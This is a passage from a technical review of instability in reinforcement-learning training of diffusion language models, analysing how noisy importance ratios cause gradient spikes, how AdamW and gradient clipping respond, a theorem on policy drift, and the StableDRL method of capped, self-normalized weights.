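A much smaller error is enough to cause a spike under the 30 percent threshold that Zhong and colleagues use. In the group of eight, a bad rollout with a ratio of only about 2.6 to 3.4 makes the update 30 percent longer. In the batch of 96, the ratio has to be about 8 to 30. It takes a larger outlier to cause a spike in a larger batch, but the batch also contains more rollouts that could become one.

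### Spikes when every weight has a cap

Putting an upper limit on every ratio prevents the 1,000-fold error, but the size of the update can still fluctuate. If wⱼ is the limited weight of rollout j and gⱼ is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, the update is

(1/G) · Σ wⱼgⱼ = (average weight in the group) × (weighted average of the gⱼ)

where G is the group size. The weighted average cannot be longer than the longest gⱼ. The average weight, however, changes from group to group with the noise, and it scales the whole update. Zhong and colleagues call this a group anomaly, as opposed to the individual anomaly of a single outlier.

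The size of this effect depends on the limits on the weights. If every weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, the average weight can make one update at most 1.5 times as long as another. But Zhong and colleagues set ε to 5 in their main experiments. By their formula, this allows weights up to 6 and sets no effective lower limit. If noise gives all eight rollouts a ratio of 0.1, the average weight is 0.1, and if it gives them all ratios above 6, the average weight is 6. The second update is then 60 times as long as the first for the same answers and rewards.

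All eight estimates would rarely be so wrong in the same direction if their errors were independent. With normal log-noise and a standard deviation of 2, the average weight of a group of eight typically varies by 38 percent of its mean under the limit of 6, and by about 7 percent under the limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Averaging over a batch of 16 independent groups would reduce the 38 percent to just under 10 percent. Large swings across a whole batch therefore require errors that many rollouts share, or a real change in the policy that moves many ratios together.

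Zhong and colleagues tested a version that limited every weight but still divided by the group size. The spike threshold did not climb as it had in their GRPO run, but spikes remained frequent and the reward eventually collapsed. They attribute this to gradient norms that repeatedly hit the upper limit. This fits the group explanation, but spike counts alone cannot confirm it, and recording the average weight at each step would test it more directly. The comparison with GRPO is also imperfect because the GRPO run used GSM8K and this one used Countdown.

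### Weights and gradient norms in training

The most direct evidence linking large ratios to spikes comes from Zhong and colleagues, who plot importance weights against gradient norms recorded during training. For ESPO, most points cluster where the gradient norm is low, but a few outliers have weights above 10⁶ and gradient norms above 10⁴. They call this shape a chimney and attribute it to the missing cap. In their account, when noise produces a huge weight for a rollout with a negative advantage, the full weight enters the gradient.

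The objective is such that the missing cap could cause these spikes, and the plot is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show the sign of the advantage. If the missing cap is responsible, huge weights should produce spikes when a rollout's advantage is negative but not when it is positive. Plotting the two cases separately would test the explanation much more sharply than the overall pattern does.

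ESPO's length normalization poses a bigger difficulty, because the plot could show ratios from before or after that step. If the plotted ratios are raw, the weights that entered the gradient were close to 1 and can't explain gradient norms of 10⁴. If they are normalized, the policy had probably already broken down. The intended explanation works best if the runs left out length normalization, but Zhong and colleagues write that they followed ESPO's original settings, at least for the run in which they counted spikes.

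The plot for StableDRL, the paper's own method, adds to the uncertainty about what the weights represent. Its horizontal axis runs from about 10 to 40, but StableDRL limits every weight to 6 under the main settings, so the plotted quantity is probably not the weight StableDRL applied to each rollout.

Large weights and large gradients can occur together without one directly causing the other. A third plot, for the ratio-free SPG, still shows a strong positive correlation between an implicit weight and the gradient norm, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to policy drift. (They label the plot "SPG-IS", which could mean a variant with importance sampling.) The same could be true of ESPO, since a policy that has drifted far from the behavior policy will have large ratios and may have large gradients for other reasons. An earlier spike could also have caused the drift that produced the large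 weight.

Comparing how often spikes occur at each inner update could help separate these possibilities. Ou and colleagues take eight inner updates per batch, and their shared masks keep every ratio at 1 during the first, so any spike there must have another cause. If spikes were rare at the first update and common at later ones, the case that noisy ratios cause them would be much stronger.

Other runs show that a large gradient norm can have causes other than the importance ratio. In Ou and colleagues' wd1 run, which used no ratio and collapsed, gradient norms reached 10³ to 10⁴. They also saw rare but extreme gradient spikes with GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty. In one successful ESPO run on Sudoku, the gradient norm spiked at around step 2,500, just as the reward jumped. They interpret this as the model working out the rules of the puzzle, so some spikes may accompany rapid learning.

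Zhong and colleagues got better evidence of causation by deliberately inflating the ratios. For a random 70 percent of the rollouts, they estimated the current policy's ELBO with as few tokens hidden as possible, in positions that were easy to predict. For the behavior policy, they hid as many as possible, in hard positions. This made the estimated ratios much too large without changing the answers or their rewards. ESPO, which normally collapsed later in training, collapsed immediately. Inflated ratios can therefore cause a collapse, but the experiment does not establish that ordinary masking noise caused the later collapse in the normal run, because that noise is much smaller and pushes ratios down as often as up.

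## How one spike moves the policy through the optimizer

Trainers normally cap the gradient's norm, and an optimizer, usually AdamW, then rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Together these operations keep the size of the step fairly close to normal, so a raw gradient with a norm of 10⁴ does not move the weights 10⁴ times as far as one with a norm of 1. They do much less to keep the step's direction normal.

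### Capping the gradient norm

If g is the gradient for a whole batch and c is the cap, the software replaces g with

g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the norm. A gradient shorter than c passes through unchanged, and a longer one shrinks to length c. Zhong and colleagues set c to 0.2 for LLaDA and to 1.0 for SDAR-8B, a diffusion model that writes in blocks. With a cap of 0.2, the software multiplies a gradient of norm 10⁴ by 0.00002 and a gradient of norm 3 by 0.067, and both end up with a length of 0.2.

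Clipping the gradient norm shrinks every component by the same factor, so the gradient's direction stays the same. This is a problem when a single rollout has set that direction. The table shows the effect of a norm cap of 0.2 on the earlier group of eight rollouts, with gradients at right angles to each other.

| Group | Raw length of update | Length after the cap | Share of the seven ordinary rollouts after the cap |
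|---|---|---|---|
| All ratios 1 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.187 |
| One bad rollout with ratio 1,000 | 125 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

The outlier takes up nearly all the length the cap allows, and the contribution of the other seven rollouts shrinks by a factor of about 350. The cap prevents a huge step, but it also removes almost all the useful signal in the batch. A larger batch helps little, since even in the earlier batch of 96 the outlier would determine almost all of the step's direction.

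A cap of 0.2 is so low that ordinary gradients probably hit it too. Zhong and colleagues plotted spike thresholds of roughly 2 to 6, which imply average gradient norms of about 1.5 to 4.6. In a separate plot, the norms for StableDRL range from about 6 to 60. These must be norms from before the cap was applied, since no gradient can be longer than 0.2 afterward. If the cap was active throughout, spikes and ordinary gradients reached AdamW with the same length. The GRPO run that collapsed followed ESPO's settings, so its cap may have been different.

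### How AdamW responds to a spike

AdamW is a version of the optimizer Adam that also shrinks the weights very slightly at each step. For every weight it keeps two running averages. The momentum, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old gradients fade. With β₁ = 0.9 the momentum covers roughly the last ten steps, and with β₂ = 0.99 the second moment covers roughly the last hundred. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

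Dividing by √v cancels out the overall scale of the gradients. If every gradient were 100 times as large, m and √v would both be 100 times as large and the step would not change. For a weight whose gradient is always 1, m and v are both 1, so each step equals the learning rate, which Zhong and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose this weight receives a single gradient of 100. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the values that Zhong and colleagues used for LLaDA, the averages become

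m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

v = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99

The step is 10.9 / 10.05, or about 1.08 learning rates, which is almost the normal size. But the spike stays in the momentum m, where its contribution is 10 at first, then 9, then 8.1, and so on, and it keeps pushing the weight in the same direction. In total, the spike moves the weight by about ten learning rates, most of it within the first 20 or so steps.

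The second moment fades much more slowly than the first. Just after the spike, √v is ten times its usual value, so an ordinary gradient has a tenth of its usual effect. That effect takes about 350 steps to recover to half its usual size.

With β₂ = 0.999, the value for SDAR-8B and a common default, v rises only to about 11. The step is 3.3 learning rates, of which the spike accounts for 3.0. The table compares these settings with a third, in which both constants are 0.99. Movement is measured in learning rates and includes only the spike's share.

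| β₁ | β₂ | First step | Total movement | Effect of ordinary gradients just after | Steps until they regain half their effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 10 | 10% | 350 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 3.0 | 30 | 30% | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 18 | 10% | 350 |

A larger spike would barely change the first step in the first two rows, because the spike's share can never exceed (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂), which is 1 for the first row and 3.2 for the second. But it would prolong the damping. With β₂ = 0.99, a spike 10,000 times the usual gradient would keep ordinary gradients below half their effect for nearly 1,300 steps. AdamW limits the step even without a cap, so much of the benefit of capping comes from preventing one bad batch from inflating v for most of a training run.

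Real gradients are noisier than this example. If a weight's gradient has a typical size of 1 but a random sign, its usual step is only about 0.23 learning rates, because the momentum averages over gradients that partly cancel. The spike's first step is about four times that size with β₂ = 0.99 and 13 times with β₂ = 0.999. Random steps also partly cancel over time, so a hundred of them typically move the weight a net ten learning rates, which is as far as the single spike moves it with β₂ = 0.99.

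All this assumes the spike reaches AdamW at 100 times the usual size. If the cap has reduced every gradient to the same length, a spiky batch moves a typical weight by one learning rate in total, the same as any other batch. Some individual weights can still move about as far as in the example, because the outlier's gradient may be concentrated in weights that usually receive very little. But for the model as a whole, one capped spike has roughly the effect of wasting one batch, and it would take many capped spikes to cause a collapse.

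### From the weights to the policy

The same distance in weight space can change the policy a lot or hardly at all. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, use a standard approximation for the effect of a small step Δθ:

KL(old policy ‖ new policy) ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a parameter change in each direction. The step appears twice in the formula, so the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one step, while ten steps in unrelated directions produce about ten times as much, if the policy is equally sensitive to all of them. By repeating a spike's direction over many steps, momentum can therefore change the policy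 substantially even though no single step is unusually large.

Melo and colleagues estimate this quantity from the model's last layer and use the estimate to find tokens that would cause an abrupt change, which they leave out of the update. Ordinary GRPO collapsed on mathematics problems when trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than usual. Under the same settings, their method stayed stable while rejecting fewer than 8 percent of tokens. The models were autoregressive, so the kind of estimation noise seen in diffusion models played no part. The result suggests that a small part of the data can cause most of the destabilizing movement.

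Momentum also determines when the policy moves. With two inner updates per batch and shared masks, noise in the ratio can cause a spike only at the second update. The trainer then samples new rollouts from the policy that the spike has just moved. In the uncapped example with β₂ = 0.99, about 90 percent of the movement caused by the spike happens after that point, during later batches whose rollouts did not cause the spike.

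Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) describe the same carry-over in deep reinforcement learning more generally. They study value functions, which predict future reward. Training a value function means solving a series of different optimization problems, and Adam's running averages carry information from earlier problems into the current one.

### Do repeated spikes corrupt the momentum?

Zhong and colleagues write that AdamW contributed to the collapse of their version that limited every weight but still divided by the group size, because the oscillating gradient norms corrupted the optimizer's momentum history.

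Suppose there is no norm cap, every tenth gradient is 100 times the usual size, and β₂ is 0.99. The second moment then settles at around 1,000 times its usual value, so each ordinary gradient has about 3 percent of its normal effect. The spikes account for more than 90 percent of the total contribution to the momentum, so the policy mostly moves in their direction.

The cap on the gradient norm makes this explanation harder to accept for this run. Zhong and colleagues trained that version in their own framework, where the listed cap for LLaDA is 0.2. If the raw norm was always above 0.2, clipping gave every gradient the same length, so the swings in length never reached AdamW. Changes in direction still did, and the same noise could have caused them, since a group with large weights outweighs the other groups in the batch. The momentum may well have been full of noise, but the oscillating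 gradient norm is not evidence of it.

They also did not test the claim separately. They report no run with a different optimizer or with the momentum reset after a spike, and no measurements of m or v. Their proof of the feedback loop assumes a plain gradient step instead of AdamW.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

The clearest evidence that Adam's settings can destabilize PPO comes from a simulated robot. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to walk, running the training for 50 million time steps instead of the usual 3 million. With PPO and Adam's standard constants of 0.9 and 0.999, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

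They found that standard Adam regularly made very large weight changes during training. They attribute these to the mismatch between the two constants, which lets a sudden large gradient enter the numerator much faster than the denominator. Setting both constants to 0.99 made the largest changes substantially smaller and learning steadier. In the table above, the same adjustment cuts the first step from 3.0 to 0.1, but it mostly spreads the movement over later steps instead of removing it.

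Performance still declined with the adjusted constants, but less severely. It held up over the long run only with an added penalty on large weights or regular reinitialization of little-used units. Many units in the original networks had stopped responding to inputs, a kind of damage that develops more slowly than a gradient spike. Large Adam steps were therefore only one cause of the collapse. The networks had just two hidden layers of 256 units, so the relative importance of these causes could be quite different in a language model.

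Adam can also produce instability without reinforcement learning. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, studied sudden jumps in the loss while training language models on ordinary text. The jumps were prominent in a model with 546 billion parameters, moderate in one with 65 billion, and absent in models with 30 and 7 billion. Their explanation has several steps:

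1. The gradients of some early layers shrink below ε, so those layers almost stop changing.
2. With the weights nearly fixed and very large batches, the gradients for these layers become similar from one step to the next.
3. An unusual batch then raises the gradients above ε, and many weights suddenly move by close to a full learning rate at once.
4. The resulting update has little to do with the direction that would reduce the loss, so the next gradients are larger still.

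They observed that a jump in the gradient norm did not always lead to a jump in the loss, and they attribute the difference to the state of Adam's averages when the unusual batch arrived. The same may hold in reinforcement learning, where a count of gradient spikes does not record the optimizer's state.

The mechanism is less likely to explain the diffusion collapses. A gradient of norm 0.2 spread evenly over eight billion weights has components of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, some 200 times the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. Reinforcement learning also uses much smaller batches, so successive gradients should be less alike. Some layers could still have gradients far below this average.

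A cap on the whole gradient does not always keep abnormal values out of Adam's averages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGC* that a spike confined to one weight matrix may barely change the total norm. Their method gives each matrix its own limit, set slightly above a running average of its recent gradient norms. In pretraining on text, the method eliminated loss spikes, counted only when the deviation was at least ten standard deviations, in three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters or a comparable mixture-of-experts design. They also deliberately triggered spikes by raising β₂, even with an ordinary cap in place. Separate limits would probably help less with an outlier rollout, because they shrink its gradient within each matrix without restoring the contribution of the other rollouts.

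Reinforcement learning of language models may not need Adam. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that momentum and per-weight scaling matter less in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a much simpler optimizer that normally does poorly on large language models, matched or beat AdamW while changing fewer than 0.02 percent of the parameters. They did not study gradient spikes, but their result makes it practical to test the momentum explanation directly. If the run with limited weights also collapsed under SGD without momentum, a corrupted momentum history could not be the cause.

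## How policy drift makes the next spike more likely

A spike may leave some bad rollouts more probable than they were when the behavior policy produced them. Their true ratios are then above 1, so a smaller estimation error can make an estimated ratio huge. Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated inner updates on one group of rollouts. Their theorem establishes the feedback loop between spikes and policy drift, but only under conditions that their training runs may not have met.

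### The drift state and the bound

The theorem considers only rollouts whose advantage is at or below some negative value −a₀, because GRPO does not cap their ratios. The drift state is the largest real change in the ELBO among them since the behavior policy:

D = the maximum of ΔELBO over the bad rollouts

At D = 1, one bad rollout has become about 2.7 times as likely, as estimated by its ELBO. In a 256-token response, this happens if each token's probability rises by only 0.4 percent on average. D is zero before the first inner update and goes below zero if every bad rollout becomes less likely, which is the goal of training.

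Let u be a ratio large enough to cause a spike. The most drifted bad rollout reaches u when its noise is at least log u − D. If F(z) is the probability that the noise is at least z, then the probability that the group's gradient norm reaches a chosen threshold H is at least

P(H) = ½ · F(log u − D)

A higher D reduces the noise needed, so the bound rises or stays the same. The table shows the bound for normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 and u = 50.

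| Drift state D | Rollout's probability relative to the start | Log-noise needed | Chance of that noise | Bound P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 times | 4.9 | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| 0 | unchanged | 3.9 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.9 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 1.9 | 17% | 8.5% |

The bound covers a single rollout, so it understates the risk to the group. If only one of four bad rollouts in a group has drifted, the chance that at least one ratio reaches 50 rises from 9.7 percent at D = 0 to 23 percent at D = 2.

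Zhong and colleagues describe this link as drift amplifying the variance of the ratios. This is true for a single rollout, where a drift of 2 in the log ratio multiplies the variance of the ratio by about 55. But drift does not change the noise in the log ratio. If every rollout in a group drifted upward by the same amount, all the weights would grow by the same factor. The update would be larger, but the effective sample size would stay the same, so a few rollouts would not dominate the update any more than before.

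### The five conditions

The proof assumes the following at every inner update:

- **C1.** Each rollout's gradient, multiplied by its advantage, has a length of at most B.
- **C2.** The noise of bad rollouts has a right tail that never reaches zero, and one fixed curve F lies at or below that tail throughout.
- **C3.** Given everything that has happened so far, the errors of different rollouts are independent.
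- **C4.** The log-probability gradient of the most drifted bad rollout has a length of at least b₀, so that a large ratio has something to multiply.
- **C5.** The multipliers of all the other rollouts have an expected total of at most W.

When the most drifted rollout reaches the ratio u, it contributes at least u·a₀·b₀/G to the update, where G is the group size. The other rollouts could cancel that contribution, but C5 limits how often they do, because by Markov's inequality a positive quantity exceeds twice its mean at most half the time. So if u is large enough, the others add up to less than a chosen fraction λ of the most drifted rollout's contribution at least half the time, which gives the ½ in the bound. C3 ensures that a large ratio on one rollout does not make large ratios on the others more likely.

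The ratio u has to be the largest of three numbers:

u = max{ 1 + ε, GH / ((1 − λ)a₀b₀), 2BW / (λa₀b₀) }

The third is hard to satisfy. In the earlier group of eight, the advantages are ±1, the gradients have length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The multipliers of the other seven rollouts total about 26 on average, so with λ = 0.1 the theorem requires u to be about 520. The bound is then 0.04 percent at D = 0 and 0.8 percent at D = 2. Markov's inequality is crude, and the true risk is probably much higher. Still, the table's value of 50 would be too low for this group.

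Some of the conditions don't fit actual training well. Zhong and colleagues write that gradient clipping typically enforces C1, but clipping usually caps the gradient of the whole batch, not the gradient of each rollout. C2 fails at the first inner update if the two policies share masks, as they do in Ou and colleagues' ESPO, because the ratio then has no noise.

ESPO's length normalization causes more trouble for C2. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by 256 tokens shrinks its standard deviation from 2 to 0.008, so even a ratio of 1.2 is 23 standard deviations from a ratio of 1. If the noise is normal, the bound is still positive but smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem is informative about raw ratios but implies almost nothing about ESPO as published.

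C5 is also hard to reconcile with a runaway process. A drift of 2 multiplies a bad rollout's expected ratio by 7.4, so a fixed W limits how far the bad rollouts can move, except for the most drifted ones.

### How lowering one rollout can raise another

A spike from a bad rollout makes that rollout less likely, so D can rise only if the same step makes some other bad rollout more likely.

Call the log-probability gradient of the outlier v and that of another bad rollout w. When the outlier dominates, the update is approximately −κv, where κ is the learning rate times the ratio times the size of the advantage, divided by G. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

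outlier: −κ‖v‖²

other rollout: −κ(v · w)

If the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, v · w is negative and the second rollout becomes more likely. The larger the ratio, the larger the push. The proof also has to allow for curvature and for the rest of the group, which leaves a guaranteed gain of

κ( −(v · w)/2 − λ‖v‖‖w‖ )

This is positive only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below −2λ. With λ = 0.1, the cosine must be below −0.2, so slightly opposed gradients are not enough.

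Even then, D need not rise. Suppose four bad rollouts have drifts of 0.5, 0.2, 0 and −0.3. D is 0.5, and the spread S between the highest and lowest drift is 0.8. A spike from the first rollout pushes it down and raises one of the others by 0.6. If the one at 0.2 benefits, D becomes 0.8. If the one at −0.3 benefits, it only reaches 0.3 and D falls. The theorem covers the worst case:

new D ≥ D + gain − S

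The guarantee that D does not fall therefore holds only when the gain is at least as large as the spread. At the first inner update all drifts are zero, so any positive gain is enough. Later, this condition gets harder to meet as the rollouts drift apart.

The ratio also has an upper limit, because the proof relies on a local approximation that holds only for small enough steps. Even with no interference from other rollouts, the largest gain the proof can guarantee is about cos²·‖w‖²/(2L), where L is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast w changes along the step. If the spread exceeds this gain, no ratio satisfies both requirements. The theorem is least likely to cover the largest spikes, which would seem the most dangerous.

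Spikes can also reduce drift. If all bad rollouts have equally noisy estimates, the one with the largest drift is the most likely to become the outlier. Its spike then lowers the probability of the rollout that was keeping D high. PPO's lack of a cap on the ratios of bad rollouts has this effect when ratios are exact, and noise does not remove it entirely.

### When every ratio has a cap

Zhong and colleagues prove a companion result for a version that clips every ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, whatever the sign of the advantage. The update can never be longer than (1 + ε)B. But the probability that the most drifted bad rollout hits the upper limit is at least F(log(1 + ε) − D), which again rises with D. With their main setting of ε = 5 and the same normal noise, this lower bound is 19 percent at D = 0, 35 percent at D = 1 and 54 percent at D = 2. So clipping alone can replace rare,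 enormous weights with frequent weights at the upper limit.

The informal version of this result is stronger than the formal one. It is about the norm of the whole update approaching its maximum, but the proof covers only the ratio of one rollout. The norm reaches (1 + ε)B only if every weight is at the upper limit and all the advantage-weighted gradients have the maximum length and point in the same direction.

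For a capped outlier to raise D in the way the proof describes, it must also dominate the group, and the cap makes that difficult. In the group of eight with ε = 0.2, the other seven weights total at least 5.6, but the proof requires a total below 1.2. With ε = 5 and λ = 0.1, the seven weights would have to total no more than 0.6, which happens in fewer than 1 in 600 groups if the true ratios are all 1. The run with clipping alone did collapse, but this mechanism is unlikely to have caused it. A fluctuating average weight doesn't fit the proof's assumptions any better, though Zhong and colleagues show that dividing by the sum of the weights removes the fluctuation.

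### A rising floor is not a rising risk

Zhong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the probability of a spike does not fall after certain spikes. This is weaker than the result they claim in their introduction, that the probability of continued divergence increases once the gradient norm passes a critical threshold. The theorem would still hold if the actual probability of a spike fell from 20 to 10 percent while the bound rose from 1.3 to 3.6 percent. The threshold H can be set to any value, so the theorem does not identify a critical value beyond which collapse must follow, and its proof does not involve the reward.

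The proof also assumes a plain gradient step, under which an outlier with ten times the ratio moves the policy ten times as far. Suppose the ratio is 1,000, the two gradients have length 100 and a cosine of −0.5, the learning rate is 10⁻⁶, and the group has eight rollouts. A plain step would raise the second rollout's log-probability by about 0.6, but capping the gradient norm at 0.2 would reduce that gain to 0.00001. AdamW then rescales the step again, so this proportionality does not hold in the actual training runs.

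The published curves do not show D either. Zhong and colleagues offer a plot as verification, but the panel that its caption describes as "drift" contains the spike threshold. That threshold follows the average gradient norm, which could rise for reasons other than a rising D.

### Each new batch resets the drift

D measures how much the current policy has changed from the behavior policy. When the trainer samples new rollouts, the current policy becomes the behavior policy and D returns to zero. The theorem applies only between these resets.

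The StableDRL runs on LLaDA took two inner updates per batch, so the loop could run at most once per batch. With independent masks, a spike at the first update can make one at the second more likely. With shared masks, the loop cannot run at all, because the first noisy ratio comes at the second update and there is no third update for the drift to affect.

The GRPO baseline probably had more inner updates in which one spike could cause another. Zhong and colleagues do not list the number, but they say they followed ESPO's original settings, and Ou and colleagues used eight. A spike at the second update would leave six more on the same rollouts. If it raised D from 0 to 2 and D stayed there, the bound in the table would rise by about 7 percentage points at each of those six updates. Taking the bound as the actual probability, that adds 0.43 expected spikes, which is too few to sustain a chain,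 because a chain dies out unless each spike causes more than one other on average. The true numbers could be higher, but they can't be calculated from the theorem.

The collapse also took far longer than one batch. It came at around 300 steps, which is about 37 batches if each step is one inner update, or 300 if each is a full cycle. Whatever built up over that time must have persisted through dozens of resets.

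Changing the number of inner updates is a rough test of whether drift destabilizes training, since more updates give the policy more time to drift. Ou and colleagues tried several settings on Countdown and Sudoku, and all of them reached similarly high rewards. Smaller values, such as 8 and 12, only sped up early learning on Sudoku. This is evidence against within-batch drift strongly destabilizing those runs. However, they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole model, and they suspect that mathematics and coding would tolerate many updates less well.

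### What could carry the loop across batches

Extending the argument requires a property of the training run that persists across batches. A spike would have to raise its value more than ordinary updates lower it, and a higher value would have to make later spikes more likely.

One possible mechanism is AdamW's momentum, which carries over movement from a spike and could make D grow faster from zero in the next batch. The theorem doesn't capture this effect because it assumes plain gradient steps, which don't use past gradients.

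The noise may also grow, because a damaged model may well have log-probabilities that are harder to estimate. The theorem leaves this out by keeping the curve F fixed. If the standard deviation rose from 2 to 3, the bound for u = 50 would rise from 1.3 to 4.8 percent even with no drift, a larger increase than raising D from 0 to 1 would cause.

*DiPOD* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, gradients computed from the ELBO move away from the true policy gradient as the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability widens. A method that kept the ELBO close to the true log-probability on the model's own outputs made training considerably more stable. The gap is a property of the weights, so it carries over to new batches. But it is a bias, while the loop between gradient spikes and policy drift depends on random error. Disagreement between orders of filling in tokens contributes to both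 the bias and the random error, so they might grow together, but that would need to be measured separately.

In autoregressive training, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that returning to earlier checkpoints or changing the data did not prevent collapse. This also suggests that the cause is more persistent than drift from a single batch.

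A trainer could look for such a property by re-estimating the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses with many fresh masks after every batch. Recording D at each inner update would show whether spikes precede higher noise, faster drift or neither. Yang and colleagues observed that ELBO-based methods were more prone to abrupt collapse when they used few random draws, and that BGPO, one such method, collapsed late in mathematics training on LLaDA. This supports the role of noise, but they did not isolate the effect of drift.

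### Do wrong answers have opposed gradients?

Within a batch, the loop depends on pairs of bad rollouts whose log-probability gradients point in opposing directions. Zhong and colleagues do not report measuring the angles between these gradients. The closest measurements come from autoregressive models, and most of them show gradients pointing in similar directions.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, compared gradients for responses to the same GSM8K prompt. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at three temperatures and kept only the 10 to 100,000 largest entries of each gradient. Two wrong answers to the same prompt had much more similar gradients than responses to different prompts did, while a right and a wrong answer had low, negative similarity. If diffusion models behave the same way, making one wrong answer less likely would usually make the others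 less likely too, and D would fall.

These are averages, but the theorem needs only one sufficiently opposed pair. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the gradients within a group concentrate in a few shared directions. However, its alignment measure counts every negative cosine as zero, so it can't show how often wrong answers oppose each other.

Opposing gradients are easier to find between prompts. *GUPO* (2026) compared the combined gradients of different prompts' groups and found that 262 of 563 pairs (46.5 percent) had a negative cosine. The proof doesn't require the rollouts to share a prompt, so one could define D over a whole batch. But W would then include many more rollouts, which would raise the ratio an outlier needs.

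There is also a general reason to expect some opposition. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes in a proof that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all the responses a model could give. Lowering the probability of one response must therefore raise that of others on average. But those others include every other possible response to the prompt, and the theorem requires one that is in the group and has a negative advantage. The identity also holds for exact probabilities, but ELBOs satisfy it only approximately.

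A spike may also do damage through the components that gradients share. Chang and colleagues explain that any component common to all the gradients in a group normally cancels, because the advantages add up to zero. An outlier ratio prevents this cancellation. In the group of eight, a bad rollout with a ratio of 1,000 makes the weighted advantages add up to −999, so the update pushes hard against whatever the responses, including the correct ones, have in common.

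Researchers have seen milder versions of this effect in autoregressive models. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers can barely raise the probability of correct ones, or even lower it. A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) predicts a stronger effect when the wrong answers have low probability and the model represents them much like the correct ones. A spike could therefore ruin the policy by suppressing good answers while D goes down, and the drift state would not reflect the damage.

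The missing measurement is fairly simple. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses the dot product of two gradients to calculate how an update on one response changes the probability of another. For a group with four wrong answers, this takes four gradients and six dot products. Repeating this in a diffusion model, before and after gradient spikes, would show whether any two gradients are as strongly opposed as the theorem requires.

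## Bounded and normalized weights: the StableDRL method and its tests

StableDRL, the method Zhong and colleagues propose, weakens the first link of the loop with two changes to GRPO. Unconditional clipping limits every importance ratio, whatever the sign of the advantage. Self-normalization divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of by the number of rollouts. The estimated ratios stay noisy, but the noise has much less effect on the update.

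### What each change does

For a group of G rollouts, the weight of rollout j and the update are

wⱼ = clip(ρ̂ⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

update = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where ρ̂ⱼ is the estimated ratio and gⱼ is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. A diffusion model has no exact log-probability to differentiate, so StableDRL borrows its gradients from the ratio-free method SPG.

The earlier group of eight rollouts shows the separate effects of the two changes. Seven rollouts have a ratio of 1, and the eighth, a wrong answer, has a ratio of 1,000 because of noise. The paper sets ε to 5 by default, so the largest possible weight is 6.

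| Method | Outlier's share of the weight | Effective sample size | Length of update, same direction | Length of update, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no outlier | 12.5% | 8 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| GRPO | 99.3% | 1.01 | 125.9 | 125.0 |
| Clipping only | 46% | 3.9 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| Self-normalization only | 99.3% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both (StableDRL) | 46% | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Clipping reduces the outlier's share of the update, and self-normalization controls the update's length. Even with both, a single wrong answer has 6/13 of the total weight. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, the update is still 43 percent longer than normal, enough to count as a spike if this group were the whole batch.

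The outlier matters much less in a larger batch because StableDRL divides each group's weights by their sum, which gives every group the same total weight. In a batch of twelve groups of eight rollouts, with all gradients at right angles to one another, the outlier would make the update only 4 percent longer. Under GRPO, it made an update from 96 rollouts 11 to 102 times as long.

The main benefit of self-normalization may be that it gives every group equal weight. Within one group, the division only rescales the gradient, and the cap on the gradient norm would remove most of that difference. The division changes the direction of the update when there are several groups, because a group whose ratios are all 6 no longer counts 60 times as much as one whose ratios are all 0.1.

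### The bound on the update, and the bias

Zhong and colleagues prove that the update always lies in the convex hull of the gⱼ, the set of all their weighted averages. The proof takes two lines. Let αⱼ = wⱼ / Σwₖ. Ratios are positive, so the αⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and

‖Σ αⱼgⱼ‖ ≤ Σ αⱼ‖gⱼ‖ ≤ max ‖gⱼ‖

The update can therefore never be longer than the longest gradient in the group. But this bound is not enough to keep training stable. The proof holds for any positive weights, so it also covers self-normalization without clipping, and training with that method collapsed quickly in the paper's ablation.

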